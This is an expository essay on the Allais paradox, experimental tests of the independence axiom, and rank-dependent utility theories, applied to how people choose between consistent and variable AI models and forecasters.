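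### Prices instead of choices

McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, argue that without strong assumptions about noise, we can infer little about people's preferences from their choices in existing experiments. In an online experiment, they instead asked 900 participants to name amounts of money. For example, a participant might name the certain amount that is as good as an 80% chance of 100, and also the prize that, won with a 25% chance, is as good as a 20% chance of 100. Anyone who obeys expected utility should name the same amount both times, because the second question only divides both probabilities by four. Someone drawn to certainty should name a smaller amount in the first question. They found no systematic preference for certainty.

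Noise also causes a problem for this method, as Echenique and Tserenjigmid explain. If a person's utility is the square root of the prize, 100 is worth 10 and an 80% chance of it is worth 8, which matches a certain 64. If the person misjudges the gamble's utility by 1 in either direction, the answers are 81 and 49, which average 65. In the scaled-down question, the person names the prize that would make a 25% chance of winning it as good as a 20% chance of 100. The 20% chance is worth 2, but the same error makes it seem worth 3 or 1. The matching prize then needs a utility of 12 or 4, so the answers are 144 and 16, which average 80. The average answers to the two questions differ by 15 even though the person obeys expected utility.

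With equal errors, this distortion makes a common ratio preference appear where none exists, so it cannot by itself explain why the valuation experiment found no such preference. Echenique and Tserenjigmid object more broadly that any pair of average answers is compatible with expected utility if the original gamble wins more than half the time, the errors in the two questions can differ in size, and the utility function can be curved enough.

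One can instead ignore the averages and count how often one answer exceeds the other. This works in the example, since each answer is larger half the time. Echenique and Tserenjigmid reply that correlated errors can make the count misleading too. Suppose each error is low, zero or high equally often, and the error in the certain amount is always one step above the error in the other answer, except that it is low when the other is high. The certain amount is then larger two times in three, although neither error is biased. But this pattern is contrived, so the objection is stronger against averages than against counts.

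### The majority-choice test

Echenique and Tserenjigmid return to choices but ask for stronger evidence. In the worked example, error reduced the share choosing the safer option from 80% to 58%, but no amount of error could have reduced it below half, because an unbiased error is always more likely to preserve the safer option's advantage than to reverse it. They therefore reject expected utility only when a majority chooses the safer option in one problem and a majority chooses the riskier option in the other. Kahneman and Tversky's results meet this condition, since 80% of respondents chose the safer option in the original problem and only 35% did in the scaled-down one.

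By this test, 41% of the 143 surveyed designs show the common ratio effect and 7% show the reverse. In the data that McGranaghan and colleagues collected for their 2024 paper, 10% show the effect and 10% show the reverse.

The test works for a single person, or for a group whose members share a preference, but a mixed group can fail it even when every member obeys expected utility. Suppose 60% of a group mildly prefer the sure prize and 40% strongly prefer the gamble. With the same kind of error as before, and leads of 1.5 and 6 standard deviations, those with the mild preference pick the sure prize 93% of the time and its scaled-down version 65% of the time. Those with the strong preference pick them 0% and 7% of the time. Overall, 56% choose the sure prize and 41% choose the scaled-down version, so the majority choice reverses without any change in individual preferences.

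McGranaghan and colleagues had raised a similar worry. They considered every pattern that a mixed population could produce if each person picks the option they prefer at least half the time, and most of the surveyed studies fall within that range. Echenique and Tserenjigmid reply that such a permissive standard can hardly ever detect a violation. They simulated a chooser who distorts probabilities and therefore breaks the axiom. The permissive standard rejected expected utility in 3 of 10,000 simulations, while the majority test rejected it in 9,727. So a study that passes the permissive standard is poor evidence that people obey the axiom, though it doesn't prove that they break it either.

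The choice of prizes explains part of the gap between 41% and 10%. For another simulated violator, Echenique and Tserenjigmid tried 3,645 combinations of prizes and probabilities, and only 383 (10.5%) produced a reversal. In all of those, the sure prize was within 20% of the gamble's average value. When one option is much better than the other, even someone who breaks the axiom has no reason to switch. So even if the preference is real, we should expect a low rate of reversals across arbitrary problems. But the simulated violator never showed the reverse pattern, so the scarcity of suitable problems does not explain why the 2024 data contained as many reversals in one direction as in the other.

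In *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) measured both effects across many combinations of prizes and probabilities and found regularities that fit none of the leading alternatives to expected utility. According to a Caltech seminar abstract for the project, they found small but significant common ratio preferences, along with common consequence preferences that were systematically the opposite of Allais's. Together these imply that people sometimes prefer a random mixture of two lotteries to either one alone. Independence rules out that preference too, so the results may still count against the axiom even though they weaken Allais's own example.

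### Raising the stakes

Allais thought certainty mattered most when the sum was large relative to a person's wealth. Some economists have argued the opposite, that people would make fewer inconsistent choices if they had more to lose. Experimenters can seldom afford to test either claim at Allais's stakes, since his 100 million francs come to about $3.25 million today.

*How Real is Hypothetical?* (Gneezy, Halevy and colleagues, 2024) tested the classic choices with 955 university students in Nairobi, where large stakes cost less. The prizes were 100 and 500 Kenyan shillings in the low-stakes version and 10,000 and 50,000 in the high-stakes version, where they equaled about one month's and five months' income for the median participant. Students playing for real money made only one choice, so they could not spread the risk over several. Those with hypothetical prizes made both choices.

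| Prizes | Chose the certain prize | Chose the 11% chance over the 10% chance | Difference in points, before rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, real | 14.8% | 5.1% | 9.8 |
| Large, real | 56.0% | 31.8% | 24.1 |
| Small, hypothetical | 27.5% | 10.6% | 16.9 |
| Large, hypothetical | 47.8% | 17.0% | 30.8 |

If everyone followed expected utility without error, the shares in each row would be equal. Multiplying the real prizes by 100 more than doubled the difference between the shares. The larger prizes also made people much more cautious in both problems, which the axiom permits. Gneezy and colleagues argue that random error is an unlikely cause of the larger difference, since error moves every share towards 50%. With large prizes, that would have lowered the 56% and raised the 32%, making the difference look smaller.

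The result passes the majority-choice test only narrowly. With 159 people facing the choice that included a certain large prize, 56% is about one and a half standard errors above half. The difference between the shares is more convincing than where either one stands relative to half, and it agrees with the finding of Blavatskyy and colleagues that larger prizes make the common consequence effect more frequent. But for the common ratio effect, their survey found fewer reversals as real prizes grow. Half the real-money designs in that survey had a top prize worth less than $34, so it is weak evidence about sums large enough to make a real difference to someone's finances for the year.

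### Do people stand by their choices?

A person who reverses their preference and then wants to change their answer on hearing why it is inconsistent has made something like an arithmetic mistake. In the most famous case, Allais presented the choices to Leonard Savage in Paris in 1952, and Savage's answers violated his own sure-thing principle. This principle is his version of independence, and it holds that an outcome people would get whichever option they chose should not affect the choice. On reflection, Savage corrected his answers.

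In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether others would follow Savage. They showed people an argument against whatever they had chosen and then let them choose again. Violations of the axiom remained the most common pattern. But the study had only 29 participants, and the prizes were hypothetical.

A later repetition with 147 participants and real money reached a similar result. Before reading anything, 41% violated the principle, and Allais's pattern was not clearly more common than the reverse. The 60 people who had violated the principle then read Savage's reasoning, which persuaded 32 of them to obey it. The 87 who had obeyed it read Allais's reasoning, which persuaded 31 of them to adopt his pattern. The overall rate of violation hardly changed, but 50 people now showed Allais's pattern and only 11 the reverse. Of those who had shown Allais's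 pattern from the start, 17 kept it and 16 switched to obeying the principle.

The lopsided result is partly due to the design, because nobody read an argument for the reverse pattern, and most of those who had chosen it gave it up. The 17 who kept Allais's pattern are better evidence, because they did so with money at stake and after reading the case against their choices, though some may not have understood the argument.

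Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck's *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022) supports Savage. They first asked people which general rules they wanted their choices to follow, and 83% picked the sure-thing principle. Of those, 75% then violated it. When they were told of the conflict, 34% of the violators changed their choices, about twice the 16% who gave up the rule, but the other half did neither. People may accept the rule more easily as a general statement than when it forbids a particular choice they still find attractive, which would explain much of the difference from Slovic and Tversky's result.

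Economists do not yet agree on how to recognise a mistake in a risky choice. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) compared three methods: looking for specific misconceptions, asking people how confident they are, and checking whether they behave the same way in a related task that has an objectively better answer. The methods identified different choices as mistakes, so it would be premature to dismiss Allais's pattern as confusion, or to treat everyone who shows it as having a settled preference.

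### Certainty or the fear of nothing

Discussions of these experiments often attribute the reversal to the appeal of certainty. In the standard problems, however, the certain option is also the only one of the four that cannot pay zero, and some researchers think certainty appeals to people only because it rules out that outcome. The two explanations predict different choices when the safe option's payoff varies a little but is never zero. That variation should make the option less attractive to people who want certainty, but not to those who only want to avoid a zero.

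Aversion to zero does not reconcile the Allais choices with independence. Giving zero a very low utility makes the gamble less attractive by the same amount in both problems, just as the cost of an apology did for the firm. To explain a reversal, people must mind going from no chance of zero to a 1% chance more than going from an 89% chance to a 90% chance. This violates independence, and theories of probability weighting try to describe it, but it concerns one particular outcome rather than variation in general. A user with this attitude might be happy with a model whose scores range from 60 to 95, but refuse one that gives a useless answer once in a hundred requests.

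### From money to models

None of these experiments involved choosing between AI models, and their percentages do not carry over to that choice. Participants knew the exact probabilities, whereas users mostly learn how often a model fails by using it. Participants also typically faced each lottery once, and Blavatskyy and colleagues excluded repeated plays from their survey. Someone who adopts a model may send it hundreds of requests, so good answers can make up for bad ones.

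The experiments do show that some people break the independence axiom in a consistent direction, and that some of them continue to do so with a month's income at stake or after hearing the argument against doing so. An analyst therefore cannot assume that every user's attitude to variable answers fits some utility function over scores. Nor can the analyst assume that a particular user violates the axiom, especially when the only evidence is that the user chose the steadier model. Across the common consequence experiments that Blavatskyy and colleagues collected, the share of participants whose choices fit expected utility ranged from 26% to 95%.

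The survey results also suggest that two features of the firm's jobs favour the reversal: an acceptable answer scores 70% as much as a brilliant one, compared with a ratio of 20% between Allais's prizes, and the probabilities are the same as Allais's. Low stakes would make the reversal less likely, and so might describing a model as failing "3 times in 50 runs", since the common ratio effect is weaker when people see frequencies.

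A good test would give each participant one of the two jobs, with real stakes, and show whether the majority choice switches from the steady model to the erratic one. Repeating the choice would show how much of the switching is error. The experimenter would also need to record whether people check the answers, because checking can produce a reversal in someone who maximises expected utility. Adding a model that varies but never fails completely would show whether people want steady answers or just to avoid useless ones.

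## How do people choose between steady and erratic forecasts and AI tools?

When psychologists have let people choose between forecasters with different patterns of error, many have preferred the more erratic one, because they care more about the chance of an exactly right answer than about the size of the misses. Expected utility theory allows this preference for risk as well as caution.

### The appeal of an exactly right forecast

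In *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, Dietvorst and Bharti (2020) ran nine studies with 4,820 participants to find out why people reject algorithms that outperform humans. They attribute it to diminishing sensitivity to error, meaning that each extra unit of error matters less to people than the one before. In Chicago Booth's example, the step from a perfect forecast to one that is off by 2 feels bigger than the step from off by 10 to off by 12.

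Someone with this attitude may choose a forecaster who is worse on average. Suppose an algorithm is always off by 4, while a human expert is exactly right 30% of the time and off by 7 otherwise. The expert's average error is 4.9. But if the penalty for an error is its square root, the algorithm's penalty is 2 and the expert's average penalty is 0.7 × √7, or about 1.85, so this person would choose the expert.

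In one experiment, participants could pay to upgrade to a different forecasting model. They offered more for a model with a higher chance of being perfect than for others with the same average performance and expected earnings. In other experiments, participants chose between two models with the same average performance and preferred the one more likely to be nearly perfect, even though it was also more likely to be far off.

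Dietvorst and Bharti also varied how predictable the outcomes were. Participants chose between their own forecasts and an algorithm that always followed the best possible strategy. More randomness lowers any forecaster's chance of being exactly right, yet it made participants more likely to rely on themselves, even when they recognised that the algorithm was better on average. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *A Cloudy Future*, the researchers concluded that better technology alone will not persuade people to use algorithms in uncertain fields. However, participants who chose their own forecasts thought they were more likely than the algorithm to be perfect, and overconfidence could explain some of that. The choices between two models with equal averages are better evidence of an attitude to risk.

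### Choices with money at stake

*Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions* (Dietvorst, 2025) followed this up with 16 studies. One described a kind of flower with up to five spotted petals. The flowers seen so far had 3.2 spotted petals on average, but the most common number was five. When about 250 people predicted the next flower, 68% gave an answer within half a petal of five. Another 250 chose between models that predicted the mean, the median and the most common value. The mean was chosen by 13% and the most common value by 61%.

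Other participants rated how happy they would be with errors of different sizes, on a nine-point scale. For the flowers, going from a perfect prediction to an error of one lowered the average rating by 2.30 points, and no later step lowered it by more than 0.95. Another group rated how happy a man would be after betting on a die roll. The first step lowered their average rating by 5.25 points and later steps by at most 0.20 each, perhaps because people think of such a bet as either won or lost.

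In four studies (3a to 3d) of about 500 people each, participants could earn a bonus that depended on the accuracy of the forecast they chose. In the first three, they watched two models make nine or ten forecasts and then picked one model for a further forecast. In 3d, they made 20 forecasts, saw a single model's forecasts alongside their own, and then chose between the model and their own judgement.

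| Study and model's errors | Average error | Expected bonus | Average square root of error | Chose this model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3a: off by 1 eight times, by 8 once | 1.78 | $0.46 | 1.20 | 13.5% |
| 3a: exact eight times, off by 9 once | 1.00 | $0.46 | 0.33 | 86.5% |
| 3b: off by between 1 and 7 every time | 3.22 | $1.07 | 1.72 | 12.7% |
| 3b: exact six times, off by 3, 7 and 11 | 2.33 | $1.01 | 0.85 | 87.3% |
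| 3c: always off by 1 | 1.00 | $0.80 | 1.00 | 92.1% |
| 3c: exact twice, off by 4 four times, by 8 four times | 4.80 | $0.80 | 1.93 | 7.9% |
| 3d: always off by 1 | 1.00 | $0.90 | 1.00 | 36.0% |
| 3d: exact half the time, off by 2 otherwise | 1.00 | $0.90 | 0.71 | 51.4% |

In Studies 3a and 3b, the popular model was exactly right more often, and in 3b choosing it cost participants about six cents on average. It also had the smaller average error, so someone who minds every unit of error equally would have chosen it too. These two results show that people do not share the usual aim of statistical modelling, which is to minimise squared error and so to avoid large misses above all, but they do not show that people like variation. In Study 3c, 92% gave up any chance of a perfect forecast to avoid errors of 4 and 8, which shows that few people care only about being exactly right.

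Only study 3d compares models with the same average error and the same expected bonus. The correct answer was a weighted sum of three numbers that participants could see, plus or minus 1 at random. The steady model left out the random part and was always off by 1. The erratic model guessed the random part, so it was right half the time and off by 2 otherwise. Each participant saw one model and chose whether to rely on it or on themselves. The share who relied on the model was 15 percentage points higher for the erratic one, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7 to 24 points. Those who relied on themselves usually earned a smaller bonus, because their own errors averaged 1.77, compared with 1 for either model. Only 2% of participants had outperformed the model during practice.

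Caution about money cannot explain the difference, because someone who disliked risk and cared only about the bonus would have preferred the steady model's certain $0.90 to an even chance of $1.00 or $0.80. A desire to be right may have outweighed that caution because the sums were so small. Dietvorst notes that people may feel differently about errors with material consequences. A patient might enjoy a daring football prediction but not want a drug dose chosen the same way.

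### What people do after seeing mistakes

Errors also change people's opinions of how good a forecaster is. In Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), participants in the main task played admissions officers and predicted how business students would rank among their classmates. Some first saw how 15 of a statistical model's forecasts compared with the true results. Others saw this comparison for their own forecasts, for both or for neither. All then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's. The bonus was $1 for each of ten forecasts within five percentiles of the truth.

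Dietvorst and colleagues found that participants who had seen a model's forecasts were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it do better than a human. They attribute this to people losing confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. This explanation concerns what people learn from errors, so we can infer little from it about how they would choose if they already knew the error rate. The aversion is also not universal. MIT Sloan (2025) describes a meta-analysis of 163 studies in which people preferred AI when they thought it more capable than a human and did not feel that the task required personal treatment.

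In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 participants watch a tool attempt to draw ten diagrams from written instructions and fail on one, three or five of them. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, with a $0.50 reward if it produced the right diagram. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under this rule, expected utility maximisers do best by bidding exactly what the chance is worth to them.

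Average bids were $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Participants who cared only about expected earnings and expected the tool to succeed as often as it had in the demonstration would have bid $0.45, $0.35 and $0.25. The actual bids were lower and fell much less steeply. Risk aversion could have lowered them, but so could doubts about succeeding on the upcoming diagrams, since participants had to write the instructions themselves. The bids do not distinguish between these explanations. The design also could not vary the tool's consistency while holding its average performance fixed, because the success rate determines both when a task has only two possible results.

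The researchers had expected errors on easy diagrams to put people off more than errors on hard ones, because surprising errors make a tool harder to predict. Average bids were $0.23 after easy-task errors and $0.25 after hard-task errors, a difference that was not statistically significant. An exploratory analysis did find a difference among people who had seen five errors and who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI. Easy-task errors also lowered participants' expectations of how useful AI would be to them more than hard-task errors did. This result fits better than the overall bids with Raux and Dreyfuss's *Human Learning about AI* (2024), in which people predicted ChatGPT's performance on mathematics problems from how hard humans find them, although its performance was unrelated to that difficulty. Errors on easy tasks may therefore change what people think of an AI system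 without much changing what they will pay to use it.

### When consistency looks like competence

People who do not know how good a system is may treat consistency as a sign of quality. *Similarity and Consistency in Algorithm‐Guided Exploration* (2025) compared two kinds of algorithm: one kept recommending options that had worked, and the other recommended new ones. Participants followed the consistent advice more often, even though the exploratory advice benefited them too. The researchers suggest that people may have taken consistency for competence. The algorithms also differed in what they recommended, so the result does not isolate a preference for steadiness.

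Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, showed each of 19 people a single answer from GPT-4 and, separately, two sets of ten answers to the same question. The researchers found no statistically significant effects on trust, but some participants said in interviews that agreement between the answers made the model seem reliable. Another participant took the differences as a sign of wide knowledge.

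Agreement between responses can be misleading, as one question in that study shows. Keira and Clarissa have brothers, Olive has a sister, Keira is the oldest in her family, and the other two are the youngest in theirs. Asked who has an elder brother, the model began eight of its ten responses by naming Keira, but the answer is Clarissa. A user might therefore prefer a steady model because they think it is right more often, which is a belief about its average quality rather than an attitude to variation.

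### Why a curved penalty is enough

None of these results shows a violation of the independence axiom. In Dietvorst's account, people choose the forecast with the lowest expected penalty, which is the sum of the penalties for each possible error, weighted by their probabilities. This is expected utility theory with penalties in place of utilities. The square-root penalty in the table predicts the majority's choice in 3a, 3b and 3c, and the erratic model's advantage in 3d. Any penalty that rises more slowly than the error would also predict that advantage.

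A violation could produce the same choices. Suppose the penalty equals the error, but a person treats the erratic model's 50% chance of being exactly right as if it were 60%. The erratic model's penalty is then 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, which is lower than the steady model's 1, so the person again prefers the erratic model. Dietvorst acknowledges that people may treat probabilities nonlinearly, and a single choice between two models cannot show whether they do.

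People would violate independence if, in a single decision, they became less sensitive to further increases in the chance of an error as that chance rose, because independence requires every extra percentage point of risk to count the same. *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms* (2021), a representative survey on uses such as credit scoring, asked how many errors people would accept and found no sign of diminishing sensitivity to additional ones. This result does not contradict Dietvorst's findings, which concern the size of errors. The survey does not test independence either, because respondents gave an acceptable error rate for a system that judges many people rather than choosing between gambles.

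### An experiment that could separate them

A better test would offer people the same two models twice, the second time with a fixed chance that neither forecast counts. Suppose the steady forecast is always off by 1, while the erratic one is exactly right with probability p and off by 2 otherwise. The experimenter first adjusts p until a participant slightly prefers the steady forecast, because people are most likely to switch their choice when the options are close. For someone whose penalty is the square root of the error, the two forecasts tie when p is about 29%. At 25%, that person would slightly prefer the steady forecast, which has a penalty of 1, to the erratic one, which has an average penalty of about 1.06.

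In the second problem, there is a 75% chance that the computer discards the chosen forecast and pays nothing. Participants choose before they learn whether it will. The extra risk is the same for both options, so it reduces the steady forecast's advantage from 0.06 to 0.015. Under any other penalty function, it would also shrink the advantage without eliminating it. A participant who consistently chooses the steady forecast in the first problem and the erratic one in the second therefore violates independence. The test needs no assumption about how people weigh accuracy against money, since each possible outcome specifies both the error and the bonus.

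As in the common ratio experiments, random mistakes will be more common in the second problem but should not produce a majority for the erratic forecast. To see which forecast each participant usually chooses, the experimenter has to repeat both problems, mixed in with unrelated choices so that participants do not just repeat answers they remember. Suppose each participant faces each problem 20 times, and the experimenter looks for people who usually choose the steady forecast in the first problem but choose it at most five times in the second. Someone who chooses at random in the second problem would have only a 2% chance of choosing the steady forecast five times or fewer. That chance would be 80% for someone who tends to choose it 20% of the time, but only 25% for someone who tends to choose it 35% of the time. Finding weaker reversals would take more repetitions, or results pooled across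 people with similar preferences.

Repeated choices make it harder to decide how to pay participants. If every choice earns a bonus, good forecasts can make up for bad ones. If the computer picks one choice at random to pay for, even the first choice probably won't count, and a participant who thinks of the whole session as one gamble never faces any choice on its own. To test whether this matters, a separate group could make just one choice that is certain to be paid, as the students in Nairobi did.

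The wording also matters. Conlisk's participants showed Allais's pattern far less often when they saw the gambles in steps, and "a 75% chance that your forecast does not count" describes one such step. Half the participants in the forecast experiment should therefore see only the final probabilities. If the reversal appeared only in that version, people might be treating a two-stage gamble differently from a single gamble with the same odds, or misjudging the small probabilities.

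To run the test with language models, the experimenter could collect and grade answers in advance, then tell participants how often each model received each grade. The computer would submit an answer from the chosen model, so that nobody could check or edit it first. The experimenter could also test for the common consequence effect by replacing the 75% chance of nothing with a 75% chance of an acceptable answer and comparing choices across the two versions.

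## How do rank-dependent theories value a variable model?

Rank-dependent theories can describe someone who makes Allais's reversal, which no utility function over scores can do alone. They do this by adding a second function that determines how much each probability counts, so the weight of an outcome depends on both its probability and its rank among the possible outcomes.

### Counting up from the worst answer

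Suppose a model's possible scores on a task, from worst to best, are x₁, x₂ and so on up to xₙ, and let Pᵢ be the probability of scoring at least xᵢ. The rank-dependent value of the model is

u(x₁) + w(P₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + w(Pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

The calculation starts with the utility of the worst answer, because the user is certain to do at least that well. It then adds each improvement in utility, multiplied by w(p), where p is the probability of getting that improvement. The weighting function w never decreases and runs from w(0) = 0 to w(1) = 1. If w(p) = p, the result is the model's expected utility.

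Model V has a 70% chance of scoring 95 and a 30% chance of scoring 5, while model S always scores 60. A user whose utility equals the score and whose weighting function is w(p) = p² values V at 5 + 0.7² × 90 = 49.1, and so prefers S even though V's average score is 68. This user could be the person with 100 invoices, for whom every point has the same value. They value V at 49.1 instead of 68 only because they weight the 90-point improvement by 0.49 instead of 0.7. V's average score would also be 49.1 if the user always received the worse of two independent answers.

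Squaring expresses caution because it is convex: its slope increases with p. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains that people with a convex function give proportionally less weight to benefits that arise in a smaller share of cases. A concave function such as √p has the opposite effect, raising V's value to about 80.

Ahmed's *Risk and Rationality*, a review of the philosopher Lara Buchak's book of the same name, applies the squared function to a coin flip that wins or loses $1. The flip is worth −1 + 0.25 × 2 = −0.50, so someone who weights chances this way would pay up to 50 cents to avoid it, even though every cent is worth the same to them. Cutting the loss by 67 cents would raise the flip's value to zero, while the prize would have to grow by $2 to have the same effect.

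### Why the weights depend on rank

Applying w to the probability of each outcome separately can make a better model look worse, though it seems simpler and psychologists did it for decades. Suppose one model always scores 80, while another scores 80 half the time and 81 the other half. Applying w(p) = p² this way values the first model at 80 and the second at 0.25 × 80 + 0.25 × 81 = 40.25. This ranking violates stochastic dominance, the principle that a model is better if it is at least as likely as another to reach every score and more likely to reach some.

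*Transforming Probabilities without Violating Stochastic Dominance* (Wakker, 1989) traces the problem to the point where two outcomes become equal. As the 81 falls towards 80, the second model's value falls towards 40. It then jumps to 80 when the two outcomes are equal, because one outcome with probability 1 has replaced two outcomes with probability 0.5 each. A concave function has the reverse problem, because its separate weights can add up to more than 1. Wakker argues that any nonlinear increasing function must cause one of these problems for some pair of probabilities.

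The solution is to apply w to the probability of getting an outcome or a better one. The second model is then worth 80 + 0.25 × 1 = 80.25. Each outcome's weight is the difference between two successive values of w, so no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. For V, the weights are 0.49 on the 95 and 0.51 on the 5.

One could also count down from the best outcome and transform the probability of doing no better than a given outcome. Wakker notes that both methods can represent the same preferences if the second replaces w(p) with 1 − w(1 − p). This turns p², which is convex, into 1 − (1 − p)², which is concave, so whether a convex or concave function expresses caution depends on the direction of counting.

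Every possible improvement makes a model more attractive only if w is strictly increasing. Someone who judges a model only by its worst answer has a w of 0 for every probability below 1, so improving only the other answers doesn't make the model more attractive to them. *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* (Easwaran 2026) shows how to give the worst answer priority without ignoring the others, by letting w rise to infinity as the probability approaches 1.

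### How the weights produce Allais's reversal

One utility function and one weighting function can now reasonably describe the firm with the routine and hard jobs. Let utility be the score divided by 100 and the weighting function be w(p) = p².

| Job | Steady model | Erratic model |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0.700 | 0.99² × 0.70 + 0.10² × 0.30 = 0.689 |
| Hard | 0.11² × 0.70 = 0.0085 | 0.10² × 1 = 0.0100 |

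In both jobs, the erratic model offers a 10% chance of scoring 100 instead of 70, which adds 0.003 to its value. It also lowers the chance of scoring at least 70 by one percentage point. This subtracts 0.0139 in the routine job, where the chance falls from 100% to 99%, but only 0.0015 in the hard job, where it falls from 11% to 10%. The firm therefore prefers the steady model for the routine job and the erratic one for the hard job.

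Rank-dependent theories keep a weaker form of the independence axiom, which Wakker calls comonotonic independence. If two options share an outcome, replacing it with another in both options cannot reverse a preference as long as the ranking of the outcomes stays the same. In the routine job, the 89 shared answers rank above the erratic model's one useless answer. In the hard job, the shared answers are useless too, so the ranking changes and the firm's preference can reverse.

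In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) found the same reversal in choices where both options depended on the same events, as they do for the firm. They offered 156 money managers a choice between $25,000 for certain and a gamble on the next day's change in the Dow Jones index. The gamble paid $25,000 if the change was below 30 points, nothing if it was between 30 and 35, and $75,000 if it was higher. Most of the managers (68%) chose the certain sum. When both options instead paid nothing for a change below 30, 77% chose the gamble. Regret theory cannot explain this reversal, so the result favours probability weighting.

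### A different shape for the common ratio effect

The squared function does not produce the common ratio effect. Multiplying every chance of winning by q multiplies both options' values by q², so their order cannot change. The same is true of any other power of p. Someone who values money in proportion to its amount and squares probabilities values a certain 3,000 at 3,000 and an 80% chance of 4,000 at 2,560. Dividing both chances by four reduces these values to 187.5 and 160, so this person still prefers the safer option.

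To produce the effect, w(pq)/w(q) has to be greater than w(p), so that scaling down the chances reduces the riskier option's value by a smaller proportion. Tversky and Kahneman's function meets this condition in the standard example:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

When γ is 0.61, their median estimate for gains, the graph is an inverted S. It is steep near 0 and 1 and flatter in between, so people respond more to a change from impossible to possible, or from probable to certain, than to a change of the same size in the middle. An 80% chance has a weight of 0.61, which makes the gamble on 4,000 worth about 2,430, less than the certain 3,000. In the scaled-down choice, the 20% chance of 4,000 has a weight of 0.261 and is worth about 1,043, more than the 25% chance of 3,000, which has a weight of 0.291 and is worth about 872.

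This function also produces Allais's reversal for the firm. With utility equal to score, the steady model wins narrowly in the routine job, 0.700 to 0.694, and the erratic model wins in the hard job, 0.186 to 0.137. Unlike squaring, the function also makes long shots attractive. A model that gives a perfect answer 5% of the time and a useless one otherwise has an average score of 5, but it is worth about 13 under this function and 0.25 under squaring. Someone who weights probabilities this way can therefore be cautious about a model that usually works and still be drawn to one that rarely does.

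### Four versions of the theory

John Quiggin published the first of these theories for known probabilities in 1982, calling it anticipated utility. Yaari (1987), in *The Dual Theory of Choice under Risk*, developed a version with a different independence axiom. Tversky and Kahneman later added rank-dependent weights to their prospect theory, and Buchak's 2013 book presented a similar formula as an account of rational choice.

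| Theory | Utility | Weighting | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiggin's anticipated utility | Any increasing function | One function for all outcomes | To describe choices |
| Yaari's dual theory | Proportional to the payment | One function for all outcomes | To explore a different axiom |
| Cumulative prospect theory | Depends on gains and losses from a reference point | Separate functions for gains and losses | To describe choices |
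| Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility | Any increasing function | One function, applied to the person's own probabilities | To say which choices are rational |

Quiggin argued that equally likely outcomes need not have the same weight. A worker might be as likely to earn one wage, down to the cent, as to win a contest for a job paying $1 million a year, but it seems natural to weight the extreme outcome differently from one in the middle of the range. His original theory also required w(0.5) to equal 0.5, but later versions do not.

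In Yaari's theory, independence applies to mixtures of payments rather than probabilities. The Experimental Economics Center (2006) describes how to construct these mixtures. For two models, we rank each model's possible answers from worst to best and average the two scores at each rank. An equal mixture of S and V scores 32.5 with probability 0.3 and 77.5 with probability 0.7. Under the squared function, it is worth 54.55, exactly halfway between V's 49.1 and S's 60.

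If a coin flip decides which model answers, the user has a 35% chance of a 95, a 50% chance of a 60 and a 15% chance of a 5, which is worth about 49.0. Someone with these preferences would rather use either model every time than let a coin decide, even though independence requires a mixture of the two to be better than V alone. No convex weighting function can make a random mixture better than both of its parts. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues found that people sometimes prefer a mixture to both of its parts, which counts against convex weighting as a general description.

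Yaari's theory avoids a difficulty that the economist Matthew Rabin identified in expected utility theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that if someone who maximises expected utility would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at any level of wealth, they must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount. Someone whose utility is proportional to money and who has a squared weighting function also turns down the first bet, but accepts the second once the possible gain exceeds $3,000.

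Cumulative prospect theory adds that people judge outcomes relative to a reference point. In Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates, a gain of x is worth x^0.88 and a loss of x is worth −2.25 × x^0.88, so losses count for more than equal gains. Their estimate of γ is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. These figures come from choices about money, but they can illustrate how expectations might affect the choice between S and V.

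A user accustomed to scores of 60 sees S as no change, and V as a 70% chance of gaining 35 and a 30% chance of losing 55. V is worth about −13 to this user, who therefore prefers S. But a user accustomed to scores of 95 sees S as a certain loss of 35, and V as a 30% chance of losing 90. S is worth about −51 to this user and V about −39, so this user prefers V. The two users can have the same utility and weighting functions and differ only in the scores they are accustomed to.

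Tversky and Kahneman's data also support separate weights for gains and losses. All 25 of their participants gave a 50% chance less than half the total weight, for both gains and losses. A single function for the whole ranking cannot produce both results, because if the better of two equally likely outcomes gets less than half the weight, the worse one gets more than half.

As Easwaran notes, Buchak's theory has the same formula as Quiggin's but a different purpose. In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, Buchak argues that rational choice involves three judgements: how much each outcome is worth, how likely each action is to bring it about, and how much risk of something worse to accept for a chance of something better. Expected utility theory lets individuals make the first two judgements for themselves but requires everyone to make the third in the same way. In Buchak's theory, the weighting function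 represents a person's own judgement about risk. A convex weighting function can make Allais's choices rational, though critics including Ahmed dispute this.

### Conditional value at risk

Several standard measures of financial risk are special cases of Yaari's formula. One is conditional value at risk, or CVaR, which in this setting is a model's average score over the worst fraction a of its answers. Its weighting function is

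w(p) = max(0, (p − 1 + a)/a).

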